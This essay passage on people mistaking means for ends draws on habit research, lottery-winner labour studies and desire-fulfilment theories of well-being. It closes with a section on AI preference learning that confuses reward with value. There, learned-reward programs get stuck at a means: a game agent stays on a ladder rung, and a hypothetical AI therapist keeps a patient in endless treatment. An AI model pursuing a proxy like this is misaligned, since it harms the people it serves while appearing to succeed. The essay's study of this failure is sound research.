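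These numbers favour Yudkowsky's view of everyday plans. Grace Vincent, one of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* that people's habits mostly agree with their intentions too. *Nearly 90% of daily actions are performed automatically, study finds*, from the news aggregator Particle News, is a less reliable source, but it puts the share of actions that were both habitual and intentional at 46 per cent. If "habitual" here means that habit started the action, people intended about 71 per cent of the actions that habit started and 86 per cent of the rest. On that reading, 19 per cent of all actions were started by habit and didn't match an intention.

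The 19 per cent is a poor estimate of how common persisting pursuit is. It could include a man who takes a biscuit every time he passes the tin without intending to, even though he still enjoys the biscuit. It would leave out the saver, who fully intends to make her transfer on the first of the month although she no longer wants anything from the money. People also act intentionally when they pursue acquired or mistaken ends, so the study couldn't have detected either kind of pursuit.

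People's explanations of their habits are another reason for caution. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* describes an online experiment in which 809 adults were asked to help, and a study in which 112 American college students reported on their everyday coffee drinking. The strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but their explanations emphasised the inner states. A student might say she is having a coffee because she feels tired, when she has one at ten o'clock however she feels.

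This is a false belief about why one acts. It would help to hide persisting pursuit, because a person with no goal left would probably name one if asked. But it isn't evidence of mistaken ends, because the student gives a purpose that has little to do with why she drinks coffee, while someone with a mistaken end overlooks a real purpose.

### Lottery winners who keep their jobs

A lottery prize can take away a reason for working. Researchers have long used this idea as a removal test, asking workers whether they would want to carry on if they no longer needed the money. Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich (2010), in *Would You Work If You Won the Lottery?*, used answers to this "lottery question" to track the American work ethic over time. About two-thirds of Americans consistently say that they would keep working, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*. The question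 has the usual weakness that the people answering it haven't won anything.

For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa by mail. They got usable answers from 117 who hadn't already retired, and whose prizes averaged $3.63 million. A hundred were still working, most of them full time for the same employer, and 17 had stopped. Those still working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of about $9.7 million for those who had stopped. Many who kept working may therefore have thought they still needed the wages, particularly as these sums are before tax.

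Some people who kept working clearly didn't need the wages. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million wrote that the prize was just a bonus and would not affect the driver's "work habits and goals in life". We can't tell from this why the driver planned to keep working. The driver may love driving a bus, like seeing the same passengers every morning, dread feeling useless at home, or be so used to getting up at five that staying in bed no longer seems possible.

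Arvey and colleagues also measured how central work was to each winner's life, using statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work". Winners who agreed more with such statements were less likely to quit, and the difference was largest among those who had won the most. The researchers explain this by saying that work gives people identity, self-esteem, status and a sense of accomplishment. Someone who works for those reasons is using her job as a means, though the finding also fits the idea that some people want work for itself. Wages were only one of her reasons for working, just as borrowing the car was only one of John's reasons for visiting Mary. To find out whether the bus driver had an acquired end, we would have to offer the same company and standing without the bus.

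The survey is also weak evidence of how many winners keep working. Only 16 per cent of recipients returned the questionnaire, and people who had quit and moved away may have been harder to reach. The researchers found almost no differences between winners who replied promptly and those who needed a second mailing, which is mildly reassuring. However, they measured attitudes only after the win, so some winners may have decided that work was unimportant after they quit. Earlier surveys by H. R. Kaplan, which Arvey and colleagues cite, disagree widely. In one, nearly 80 per cent of $1 million winners quit, as did about a quarter of $50,000 winners. In another, only 11 per cent of winners quit. The size of the prize plainly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation if the 11 per cent is lower than the figure for $50,000 winners.

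Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, avoided these problems by using official earnings data instead of survey replies. They linked the data to Swedish lottery records for about 200,000 players aged 21 to 64, and compared people whose prizes differed only by chance, such as winners of a large and a small prize in the same draw. For every million kronor won (about $140,000), winners earned about 11,000 kronor less a year, or 5.5 per cent of average earnings. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and the share with earnings from work fell by about two percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

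Most of these people could still have been working purely for money. A million kronor was only about six years' income for a typical Swede, and it raised the average winner's lifetime wealth by 21 per cent. Someone who worked only for money and became a fifth richer would have reason to work a little less, but not to resign. Cesarini and colleagues found that the main results can be explained by a standard economic model in which people trade income against leisure over their lives. The model doesn't assume that people are confused about their goals or have a special love of work.

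The timing of the response is better evidence about whether people keep pursuing a means after losing their reason for it. Winners cut back on work almost immediately, and the effect stayed roughly the same for ten years. If many had lost their reason for working and carried on from routine, we would expect them to have cut back further as the routine wore off, as the learner with the car key did over several wasted trips. Some routines may never wear off, and a job with fixed hours makes it hard to cut back gradually, but the steady effect is still a reason to doubt that habit kept most winners at work.

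### Savings that retired people leave alone

Many retired people spend their savings slowly, and some die with most of the money untouched. From outside, their behavior looks just like the saver's. If they saved the money in order to spend it in retirement, something seems to have gone wrong.

But a woman of sixty-five doesn't know whether she will die at seventy or at a hundred, or whether she will need years of nursing care. Large savings protect her if she lives long or needs that care. If she dies at eighty with the money unspent, she was no more confused than someone who insured a house that never burned down. She may also want to leave the money to her grandchildren. In both cases the savings are a means, even if she never spends them.

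This makes unspent savings even harder to interpret than winners who keep working. A winner who no longer needs wages has lost one reason to work, whereas a retiree has more reason to fear running out of money, since she can't easily earn it again. The best test would be retirees with a guaranteed income for life, full insurance against medical and nursing costs, and nobody to leave money to. If many of them still lived far below their means, caution and generosity couldn't explain it. Even then, some might already have everything they wanted, and others might care about being thrifty rather than about how much they have saved.

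Innovations Report's *Lottery winners do not want their winnings to change them* describes research by the sociologist Anna Hedenus, who found that Swedish lottery winners spent cautiously. They admired thrift, worried about buying the wrong things or running out, and didn't want their friends to think that they had changed. They also said that the money gave them more security, freedom and independence. A winner who leaves most of the prize in the bank may be getting what she wants from it every day. The same could be true of the saver if she once wanted the money for Lisbon but now wants it so that she can sleep well.

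### Asking first and removing later

Researchers can't measure this confusion just by asking people what they value for its own sake, because confused people have false beliefs about exactly that. A woman who wants money for itself and a woman who only thinks she does would give the same answer. Questionnaires about values also tend to attract people who enjoy thinking about their values, and these people may be less confused than others, or confused in more complicated ways.

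There is no estimate of how common mistaken ends are, because nobody has compared what a broad sample of people call their ends with what they do once the consequences disappear. The evidence on acquired ends is slightly better. Some lottery winners who keep working probably have them, but a survey can't separate those people from winners who come in for the conversation. Persisting pursuit may be common in small daily actions, because habit starts many of them. It is less clear whether it also keeps people in careers or savings plans for years, and the Swedish earnings records are some evidence against this for work. The evidence therefore gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim about errands, but Soares's claim about life goals remains untested.

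A direct test would ask people why they pursue something and then take away what it gets them. Suppose a supermarket chain decides to stop exchanging its loyalty points for groceries but keep the points counter running in its app. It agrees to end the exchange a year early for half its customers, chosen at random. Before any customers hear about this, researchers ask a representative sample of them why they collect points, and look up how far they have gone out of their way to do so, for instance by buying a more expensive brand that earns double. The researchers then make sure that those who have lost the exchange understand that their points now buy nothing, and follow everyone for a year.

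A customer had a mistaken end if she said she collected points for their own sake but lost interest within days. Another has probably acquired an end if she joined the scheme for the free groceries but, a year later, still pays extra for double points and changes brands when the offer moves. A third is in persisting pursuit if she scans her card at every visit but never changes what she buys and doesn't bother to replace a lost card. The customers who could still exchange their points would show how many people tire of collecting them anyway.

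The result would apply to points, which few people have built their lives around, and researchers can't make a person's money worthless to see what she does. For money and work, the best opportunity may be surveys that interview the same people every year. If these surveys asked everyone what they wanted their jobs and savings for, researchers would already have answers from the people who later won a lottery or inherited a house.

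## Which desires count when fulfilment is the guide

Suppose the saver's son wants to spend a thousand pounds on his mother in the way that does her the most good. He could pay it into her savings account or book her a week in Lisbon. She tells him she would rather have it in the account. If her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires, the account seems to be the better choice, but only if this desire is one that counts.

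### Why defenders count only ends

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. In hedonistic theories, a person's good depends on how happy her life is. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for her whether or not she wants them. In desire-fulfilment theories, her good depends on whether she gets what she wants. Their main appeal is that they tie a person's good to what she cares about. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) quotes with approval the philosopher Peter Railton, who called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good."

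Fulfilment here doesn't mean a feeling. A desire is fulfilled if the thing wanted comes about, even if the person never hears of it. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version of the theory, in which the value of a life for the person living it is

(total strength of her fulfilled desires) − (total strength of her frustrated desires)

Only desires for ends count toward how well off a person is. If Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player just to hear the Pixies, he is better off only if he hears the Pixies.

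Counting desires for the means as well as the end would count one good several times. If a man's desire to hear a band has a strength of 5, and his desire to turn on the player counts for another 5, he gains 10 from the song. A neighbour who also has to fetch the disc and plug in the player gains 20 from the same song, if each step counts for 5. This way of counting implies that we could improve people's lives by putting more steps between them and what they want.

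Counting desires for means would also imply that people benefit from getting useless things. If a man wants to give his sister penicillin to cure her infection, but the infection resists the drug, he fulfils his desire to give it to her even though she is no nearer to recovering. It would be odd to say that his life had gone a little better because he gave her the pills.

Most desire theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake, but Heathwood came to doubt this restriction. In his example, a father badly wants to see A's on his son's report card, and the card arrives with straight A's. That seems good for the father, even if he wants the A's only for what they lead to and would have to think hard to say what that is. But suppose the school had mixed up his son's card with another boy's and never found out. The father's happy evening was presumably worth something to him,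 but it is less clear that he gained anything else from seeing the A's.

*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* gives two further reasons for staying neutral on the restriction. Desires for means are hard to tell from desires for ends, and there may be no desires for means at all, a possibility the paper credits to Murphy (1999). A person might have only a desire for the music and a belief about what the player does. In that case the theory wouldn't need to exclude anything, but the son would still have to find out whether his mother desires a larger balance or only has a belief about what it would bring.

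### Three mothers, one request

If she has mistaken her account balance for an end, she still wants to travel but has forgotten this. Her son then gives her nothing she wants by paying a thousand pounds into an account she never draws on. She will thank him sincerely, and the pleasure may be worth something to her, but the week in Lisbon would have been a better present.

If she is in persisting pursuit, she wants neither the trip nor the balance, so neither present fulfils a desire, and he might do better to take her out to lunch. One could object that she must want the balance in some sense, since she freely pays into it every month. Heathwood answers by distinguishing two senses of "want", using an example from Justin Gosling. Gosling imagines sitting indoors after a morning's work, longing for a walk in the country. A depressed acquaintance who depends on his company sends a note, and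 with a sinking heart he goes to see the man instead. He wanted to go in the sense that he chose to, but the visit had no appeal for him, and in the more ordinary sense he didn't want to go at all.

Heathwood thinks that only desires in the ordinary sense, in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, bear on how well her life goes. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man whose strange state makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and gets nothing out of it, so we wouldn't do him a favour by leaving radios around for him. If the saver makes her transfers in the same spirit, her son does her no favour by adding to them.

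This need not exclude people who want things calmly. Heathwood considers a being that excels at chess and always tries to win, but never finds winning appealing and doesn't mind losing. He thinks winning does such a being no good. He warns against picturing it as Spock from *Star Trek*, because Spock has feelings and even cries. A reserved woman who never smiles at her bank statement might still be dismayed if the figure went down, and her dismay would show that she cares about it.

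Heathwood hopes that his distinction can replace the one between means and ends, because the two usually agree. They disagree in some cases where a person mistakes a means for an end. A woman who wants savings only for travel may sincerely believe that the savings themselves are what matters, and be delighted to see them grow. She is then attracted to a larger balance, even though she wants it only as a means. On Heathwood's later view, a deposit might therefore benefit her, just as the report card benefited the father. But if the court has permanently frozen her account and the letter telling her so was lost in the post, she is thrilled each month by money she can never spend, and she would be heartbroken if she knew. It seems wrong to say that her life is going better in the way she thinks it is. This is a reason to keep counting only desires for ends, perhaps while also requiring that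 the person be attracted to what she desires.

If the balance is an acquired end, she wants it for itself and it attracts her. Her desire then meets both restrictions, so the theory implies that her son should make the deposit.

### Is a larger balance good for the woman who loves it?

Many people will feel that something has gone wrong here, perhaps partly because they imagine what else her saving does to her. Heathwood distinguishes what is bad for a person in itself from what is bad for them on the whole. In his example, a thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. If we count only the time before he falls ill, he is better off for having drunk, because he is no longer thirsty. The drink is bad for him only because the sickness that follows frustrates many of his other desires. The simple theory can therefore say that he would have been better off without the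 drink.

The same applies to a saver who leaves the heating off to save more money. If the extra growth in her balance fulfils a desire of strength 5 and the cold frustrates one of strength 7, she is worse off by 2, so according to the theory she should turn on the heating. The theory implies only that the growth of the balance counts for something, and that a gift of money from her son, which costs her nothing, is a gain.

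Others will object to where the desire came from. Heathwood considers desires that advertisers create, such as a sleepless man's craving for a vacuum-powered haircutting device he has just seen on television. Often he will no longer want it by the time it arrives. On Heathwood's version of the theory, he then gains nothing, because a person benefits from a thing only if she wants it while she has it. A saver who reaches her target and feels flat gains nothing either. But if the man is glad to have the device and stays glad, Heathwood says it benefits him, however he came to want it. If someone objects that the desire isn't really the man's own, Heathwood replies that this can only mean it conflicts with many of his other desires, which the sum already includes.

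That reply is harder to accept when captivity has worn away a person's other desires, as with Allport's prisoner who loves his shackles. If nothing else appeals to him any more, the theory implies that the shackles are good for him. A defender of the theory can add that captivity did him enormous harm, since he would have had far more to want and enjoy in a free life. Still, anyone who thinks he gains nothing from his shackles should reject the theory. The saver's case is milder, because nobody forced her to love her balance and she still has other things in her life.

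Perhaps the problem is that a number is a silly thing to care about for its own sake. John Rawls imagined a man who wants only to count blades of grass on lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics but would rather count grass. A woman who watches the balance of a frozen account rise resembles him. Heathwood agrees that the grass-counter's life lacks excellence and achievement, but says that these are different from how well off he is. Taking him away from his lawns might harm him, which would be hard to explain if counting did him no good.

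Heathwood is probably right that stopping him would hurt him. But someone who thinks achievement is part of what makes a life good *for the person who lives it* will not accept that achievement belongs on a separate scale, and we can't tell from the example who is right. Parfit describes a view that combines the two sides, on which a person benefits from having things like knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and neither the having nor the wanting is worth much alone. On that view, the deposit does little for a woman who loves her balance, because a balance is not one of those things. A week of Lisbon's architecture would also do little for her if she had no wish to see it.

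*Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* takes the opposite view, that a desire is relevant to a person's welfare if and only if something about its object attracts her. The saver's desire easily meets this condition, because she likes to see the figure go up.

Parfit also asks whether we should simply add desires together. Suppose he injects someone with a drag that makes her wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't painful unless she has to wait more than an hour, and the dose gives her no pleasure. She has supplies for life, so she fulfils the desire every day. If we add up these fulfilled desires, they outweigh her mild regret at being addicted, so Parfit has improved her life. He finds this implausible and suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole.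 She would prefer not to be an addict, so on this view the injections do her no good.

The saver might have a global preference against her love of money. Considering her life as a whole, she might prefer to have been someone who spent her money on her friends. If so, Parfit's theory implies that her son should not encourage her saving. But she might equally look back on thirty years of careful saving with satisfaction. Her acquired end would then be part of a global preference, and on Parfit's theory the saving would count in her favour.

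Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, thinks that the drug example misleads us. It is hard to imagine taking no pleasure in something while strongly wanting it and knowing that one is getting it. If the person in the example enjoys the dose and it has no bad effects, "addiction" is the wrong word, and Parfit has done roughly what a friend does by introducing her to morning coffee. Her regret counts against the dose, but Heathwood compares it to the discomfort about innocent pleasures that a strict religious upbringing can leave. He doesn't see why a weak objection to one's own enjoyment should outweigh the enjoyment. This reply works well for a saver who is a little embarrassed by how much she likes her account statements. It works less well for one who objects strongly, but a strong objection also weighs heavily when we add desires up.

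It is harder to say whether we could benefit people by giving them new ends. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to her now, but the offer includes a pill that will gradually make her want them all, and she will then get much more of what she wants than she would in her old life. Heathwood accepts that she would be better off, though he wouldn't take the offer himself and doesn't think it irrational to refuse. If we judged the new life by her present desires, we would also have to say that someone with no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine would gain nothing by trying it, even if she would love it.

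A bank could then benefit its customers by teaching them to love their balances, as long as the balances kept rising and the customers didn't start to want other things less. The second condition is hard to meet, because a woman who learns to love her balance usually stops buying plane tickets. Even so, this implication is stranger than the one about the deposit. A person can accept that the saver gains from getting what she already loves and still doubt that anyone should try to make people love such things.

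Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory is probably false, for a different reason. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, the theory implies that Parfit's life has gone better. Parfit would count only desires about one's own life. This restriction wouldn't exclude the saver's desire, because the savings are hers, even if they grow without her knowing.

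### Counting only informed desires

Many philosophers have tried to repair the theory by counting what a person *would* want if she knew the facts. Henry Sidgwick considered a version in which her good is what she would now want if she accurately foresaw and vividly imagined where every course open to her would lead. Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject it, which people who quote Sidgwick seldom notice. The modern versions come from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

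In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they matter, with nobody praising, scolding or rewarding her. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this. He named four kinds of desire that he expected to fade, and the saver could have any of them. She might have come to love saving because of a false belief, such as that people who spend always end up destitute. She might have learned to dislike spending from her parents' disapproval, although nothing in her own experience would have produced the dislike. She might have generalised from an unusual case, as when one ruined holiday puts a person off travel for life. Or she might crave money so strongly because she went without it as a child.

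These are faults in desires for ends, so Brandt's test can weed out some of those desires as well as useless means. It is unclear whether it would remove the saver's love of her balance. Suppose she pictures the frozen account, and the money that nobody will ever spend, every evening for a month. If her attachment was only a stored value, it should fade, as the car key's value did, but if she has come to enjoy the balance itself, some of it should remain. A saver who knows the money is useless to her and likes watching it anyway has no false belief for the exercise to correct.

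If she grew up hungry, vividly reminding herself that she now has a pension and a full larder might weaken her craving to an ordinary fondness. But it might not, since Allport thought that people seldom lost a phobia by learning where it came from. We can get an answer from Brandt's test only once we know how a particular person's mind would respond, and the answer may differ for two women who love their bank balances equally.

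Counting only the desires that would survive vivid reflection can also exclude too many. A woman who enjoys sausages might lose her taste for them if she thought long and vividly enough about the slaughterhouse, although she made no mistake in liking how they taste.

The test is better suited to a means mistaken for an end, because keeping the facts in view is a thorough way of doing the removal test. In that case, the theory didn't need this repair to exclude the saver's wish for a larger balance, since she never wanted the balance as an end. But the repair gives us a way to find that out when her own report is wrong.

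Railton instead defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want or pursue if she saw her situation with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning. Rosati (1995) quotes the definition in full in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this fully informed self the "Ideal Advisor".

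Railton's wording matters because knowledge can destroy a desire without making its object any less good for someone else. A saver who knew every street in Lisbon would have nothing left to discover there and might not want to go. She could still want her actual self, who has never been, to see it. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) discusses the worry that an informed self may differ too much from the actual person, and treats this wording as a way around it.

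The adviser, who is the saver's fully informed self, could also reject an acquired end that passes Brandt's test. Having seen how the saver's life would go if she took up the cello, the adviser might want her to forget the balance and love music instead. But this advice depends on what the adviser cares about. If she still loves balances as much with full knowledge, she may want the saver to go on saving, and may even recommend the desire because it is so easy to satisfy.

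Information probably changes the saver's prospects more by adding desires than by removing them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who would love pineapple if he tried it. He has no desire for it now, so the simple theory may miss something that would be good for him. The saver could likewise love her balance and not know what she would love more. Her son might then have reason to buy the ticket without thinking she is confused about anything.

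### Who is the informed self?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because the adviser has to compare all the lives a person could lead, but can learn some of what she needs to know about a life only by living it. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in two versions in a forum post, *Against utilitarianism*.

In the first version, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Suppose she spends thirty years travelling and then thirty years as the saver, at home with her bank statements. She won't find out what the saver's life is like for the saver, who has no memories of Lisbon to compare it with. In the other version, she forgets each life before beginning the next and regains all her memories at the end. She then knows what each life was like from the inside, but the lives gave her different standards.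 As a traveller she thought the saver's evenings were a waste, and as the saver she thought the traveller was running away from something. It isn't clear which of them should give the verdict, or why a woman overwhelmed by the memories of a hundred lifetimes would judge better than either. Murphy quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limits the theory idealises away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value."

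Gwern's post replies that this assumes the adviser must never be wrong. If she only has to be a good judge, she can miss some of what a life is like, or waver between two verdicts. The post also collects answers from others. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as when we rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks she could judge a life well from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. One reader suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, neither life may be better for her.

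Given these replies, the theory can still serve as a rough guide. The son can reasonably think that his mother would enjoy Lisbon more than another line on her statement, even though he has lived neither life. The replies give weaker support to the claim that the adviser's wishes are what *makes* something good for her, because if a definition gives two answers to one question, we need a reason for choosing between them. We could avoid the choice by accepting that the lives are incomparable, but if that is often so, the theory will give little guidance on the large choices for which people want advice.

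Murphy suggests a more modest condition. It might be enough for the saver to know that the account is frozen, what her pension covers and what a week abroad is like, without knowing about every possible life. That avoids most of Sobel's problems, but somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and that choice could affect which desires count.

Rosati questions the adviser's authority, asking why the actual woman should care what the adviser wants, even if such an adviser existed. The adviser may have become a stranger to her, and Sobel suggests that the adviser might even find her actual self so pathetic that she would wish her dead. Gwern replies that this assumes an ideal judge would react as a human being does. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also thinks that the theory can't properly address what kind of person to be, because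 it identifies a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals. The saver, for example, might be very thrifty and still admire generous people and wish to be one. Beaulieu answers that her ideals are among her motives, so an adviser who begins with everything that moves her will begin with those too. This seems right for ideals she already has, but it doesn't help with ones that would occur to her only after she had changed.

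David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. We keep a watch's batteries charged because we want it to show the correct time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no problem. Similarly, if wanting a large balance makes it good for a saver, there seems to be nothing for her to get right with better information. One answer is that when a person lacks information, her desire may not be about the thing itself. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. She wants the marriage she imagines, and with better information she would consider the one she would actually get. This is a good reason to correct false beliefs about what one wants, but it doesn't apply to a saver who already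 sees her balance for exactly what it is.

### Correcting people and overriding them

If what is good for the saver can differ from what she asks for, her son may think he knows better. He could hide her bank card, cancel the monthly transfer or tell her that the savings account has closed. Every version of the theory that excludes some desires seems to invite such interference, especially the informed versions, because he can claim he is doing what she would want if she understood her own life.

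Counting every actual desire for an end wouldn't remove the danger, because the simple theory also implies that the man at the polluted river would be better off if somebody stopped him from drinking. But a theory of what is good for people doesn't determine what anyone may do about it. Heathwood insists on this in answering a different objection. He says that such a theory implies, at most, what a person ought to do for her own sake, which can differ from what is right. He also doubts that everybody else has a reason to bring something about just because it would be good for her. A surgeon may be certain that an operation is best for a patient, but still isn't permitted to perform it on a competent adult who refuses.

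This answer is correct, though it may not reassure the saver. If a son already believes he may manage his mother's affairs for her own good, he needs only a theory of what is good for her, and this one gives him grounds for ignoring what she says. The objection to his interfering has to come from elsewhere, such as her right to run her own life whether or not she runs it well.

The theory gives some practical reasons for restraint. Most people want to make their own decisions, often very strongly, and many want this for its own sake. If he cancels the transfer behind her back, he frustrates that desire and probably her wish to trust him. He may also have misread her, because she gives the same answer and makes the same payments in all three conditions. People can be wrong about why they want things, but the strangers whom Morris and colleagues paid to guess did worse than the choosers.

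He can correct her beliefs without taking the decision away from her, for example by asking what the savings are for, reminding her about Lisbon, or lending her a guidebook. If she has mistaken the savings for an end, she may then decide to go, but if she values the balance for its own sake, she can still ask for the deposit. He wouldn't be overriding her by declining to make it, because the thousand pounds is his and she has no claim on it.

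The question becomes more pressing if she loses the ability to decide and he takes charge of her money under a power of attorney. He then can't avoid asking whether she wanted the balance for itself. If he believes she wanted it only for what it could buy, he should spend it on making her comfortable. If he believes she loved to see it grow, he has some reason to leave part of it alone and show her the statements for as long as she still enjoys them.

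## Inferring ends from choices

A son who manages his mother's money under a power of attorney may have only her past choices to go by. Thirty years of bank statements show that she repeatedly chose saving over spending, but they don't show why she did.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the same problem with a smaller choice. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant tries to learn what she likes. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them only because she thinks they are good for her. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier kind.

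Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference* assumes that people choose rationally, so if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, her choice reveals that she prefers vegetables. An economist can then describe her with a utility function that assigns 2 to vegetables and 1 to ice cream. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies this approach to machines that infer goals from behaviour. It starts from Afriat's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a record of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function.

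The figures 2 and 1 fit both explanations of Alice's choice. A greengrocer can decide how many carrots to order without knowing which explanation is right, but a restaurant thinking of adding a healthier ice cream to the menu needs to know, because Alice would switch to it if she eats vegetables only for her health. Economists can predict a lot without knowing why people want things, as long as the options stay much the same.

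### Reward and value

The *reward* of a situation is what it is worth in itself, and its *value* also includes what a person expects to follow from it. Means often have a high value but little or no reward. For the woman who drove to the shop for chocolate, holding the car key had a reward of 0 and a value of 8.1.

A program that learns from human choices can confuse the two. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips and say which they prefer. The program assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip, and that they are more likely to choose a clip the further its total is ahead:

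P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards in clips A and B. If the totals are equal, a person chooses A half the time, and if A's total is higher by 2, she chooses it 88 per cent of the time. The program adjusts the rewards it has recorded until they predict people's choices as well as possible.

But people also care about what will happen after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone who compares clips of chess games and cares only about winning. She will often prefer the clip in which her side captures the queen, because that makes a win more likely. A program that ignores her expectations could conclude that she likes capturing queens. They propose that people instead score a clip by adding the value of its final situation to the rewards along the way:

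score = rewards during the clip + value of the situation where it ends

Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues describes what happens if people choose this way but the program assumes that they only add up rewards. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link every situation to every other, and there is unlimited data. Then the program learns the person's *values* as rewards, apart from a constant. Both clips start in the same place, so she can only be comparing the values of the places they lead to, and the program records the difference as a difference in reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

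There is some evidence that real people choose like this. Christiano and colleagues found that the rewards their program learned included anticipated ones. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people who give a learner feedback often judge an action against the best one available, rather than by the immediate reward it brings.

### A long stay at the airport

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm the confusion can do with an example that has three situations: a common one with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward M. Suppose these are a traveller's days at home, at the airport and in Lisbon. If she looks for a flight while at home, she has a small chance ε of being at the airport the next day. From the airport, she can either stay there or fly to Lisbon, where she is certain to arrive the next day. After one day in Lisbon, she is back at home.

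Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. If she always travels when she can, a full round takes on average 100 days at home, one at the airport and one in Lisbon. Her average reward is then (−1 + 20) / 102, or about 0.186 a day, which is the best she can do. She gets the worst average, −1 a day, if she goes to the airport and stays there forever.

Now suppose a program plans her days to maximise the rewards it has recorded. It has the right rewards for home and Lisbon but may have the wrong one for the airport.

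| Reward recorded for a day at the airport | Recorded average if she travels | Recorded average if she stays at the airport | What the program chooses | Her true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.186 | −1 | Travelling | 0.186 |
| 0 | 0.196 | 0 | Travelling | 0.186 |
| 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.25 | Staying | −1 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1 | Staying | −1 |

The program can wrongly record the airport as no worse than home and still plan perfectly. But if it records the airport as worth more than about 0.198, it keeps her at the airport permanently. That is an error of only 1.2, when a day in Lisbon is worth 20. The program then counts a day at the airport as slightly pleasant, and she can spend every day there, whereas she can be in Lisbon only about one day in 102.

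If the program confuses reward with value, its error will probably be much larger than that. If we measure each day's reward against the average of 0.186 and set the value of being at home to 0, being in Lisbon has a value of 19.8 and being at the airport has a value of 18.6. The airport's value is high because a traveller there has finished the long wait for a flight. Even if the program's rewards were 93 per cent true reward and only 7 per cent value, it would assign the airport a reward of about 0.37 and leave her there.

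Theorem 1 generalizes this result within the three-situation example. The program will choose to stay at the means, however small the share of value in the mixture, if the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. Theorem 3 shows that a program that learns its rewards from choices, as Theorem 2 describes, stays at the means for any ε below 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). When ε is 1/100, this threshold is about 1.01, so the end needs to be worth only slightly more than the means costs.

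Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment vulnerable. First, it contains highly rewarding situations that nobody can visit often. If the traveller could always get from home to the airport by the next day, a round would take three days, and the program would leave her at the airport only if it recorded a day there as worth more than 10. Second, it contains high-value situations that are easy to visit often but have rewards well below average. If a day at the airport were as pleasant as her average day, she would lose nothing by staying.

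The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both properties. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key and can complete the level only once. When Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained a program on rewards learned from people, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist treating a patient who washes his hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to wait a minute before washing, then progressively longer. A program that had learned to count each short delay as a success could keep asking for one-minute delays forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

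The company selling the therapist would presumably notice and correct that mistake, but Marklund and colleagues expect that the program might then get stuck at some other means. They also admit that their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-situation example, and that their definition, which requires the recorded rewards to be an exact mixture of reward and value, is probably too strict for real settings. The video game, though only a game, is therefore better evidence than the theorems that the problem occurs in practice.

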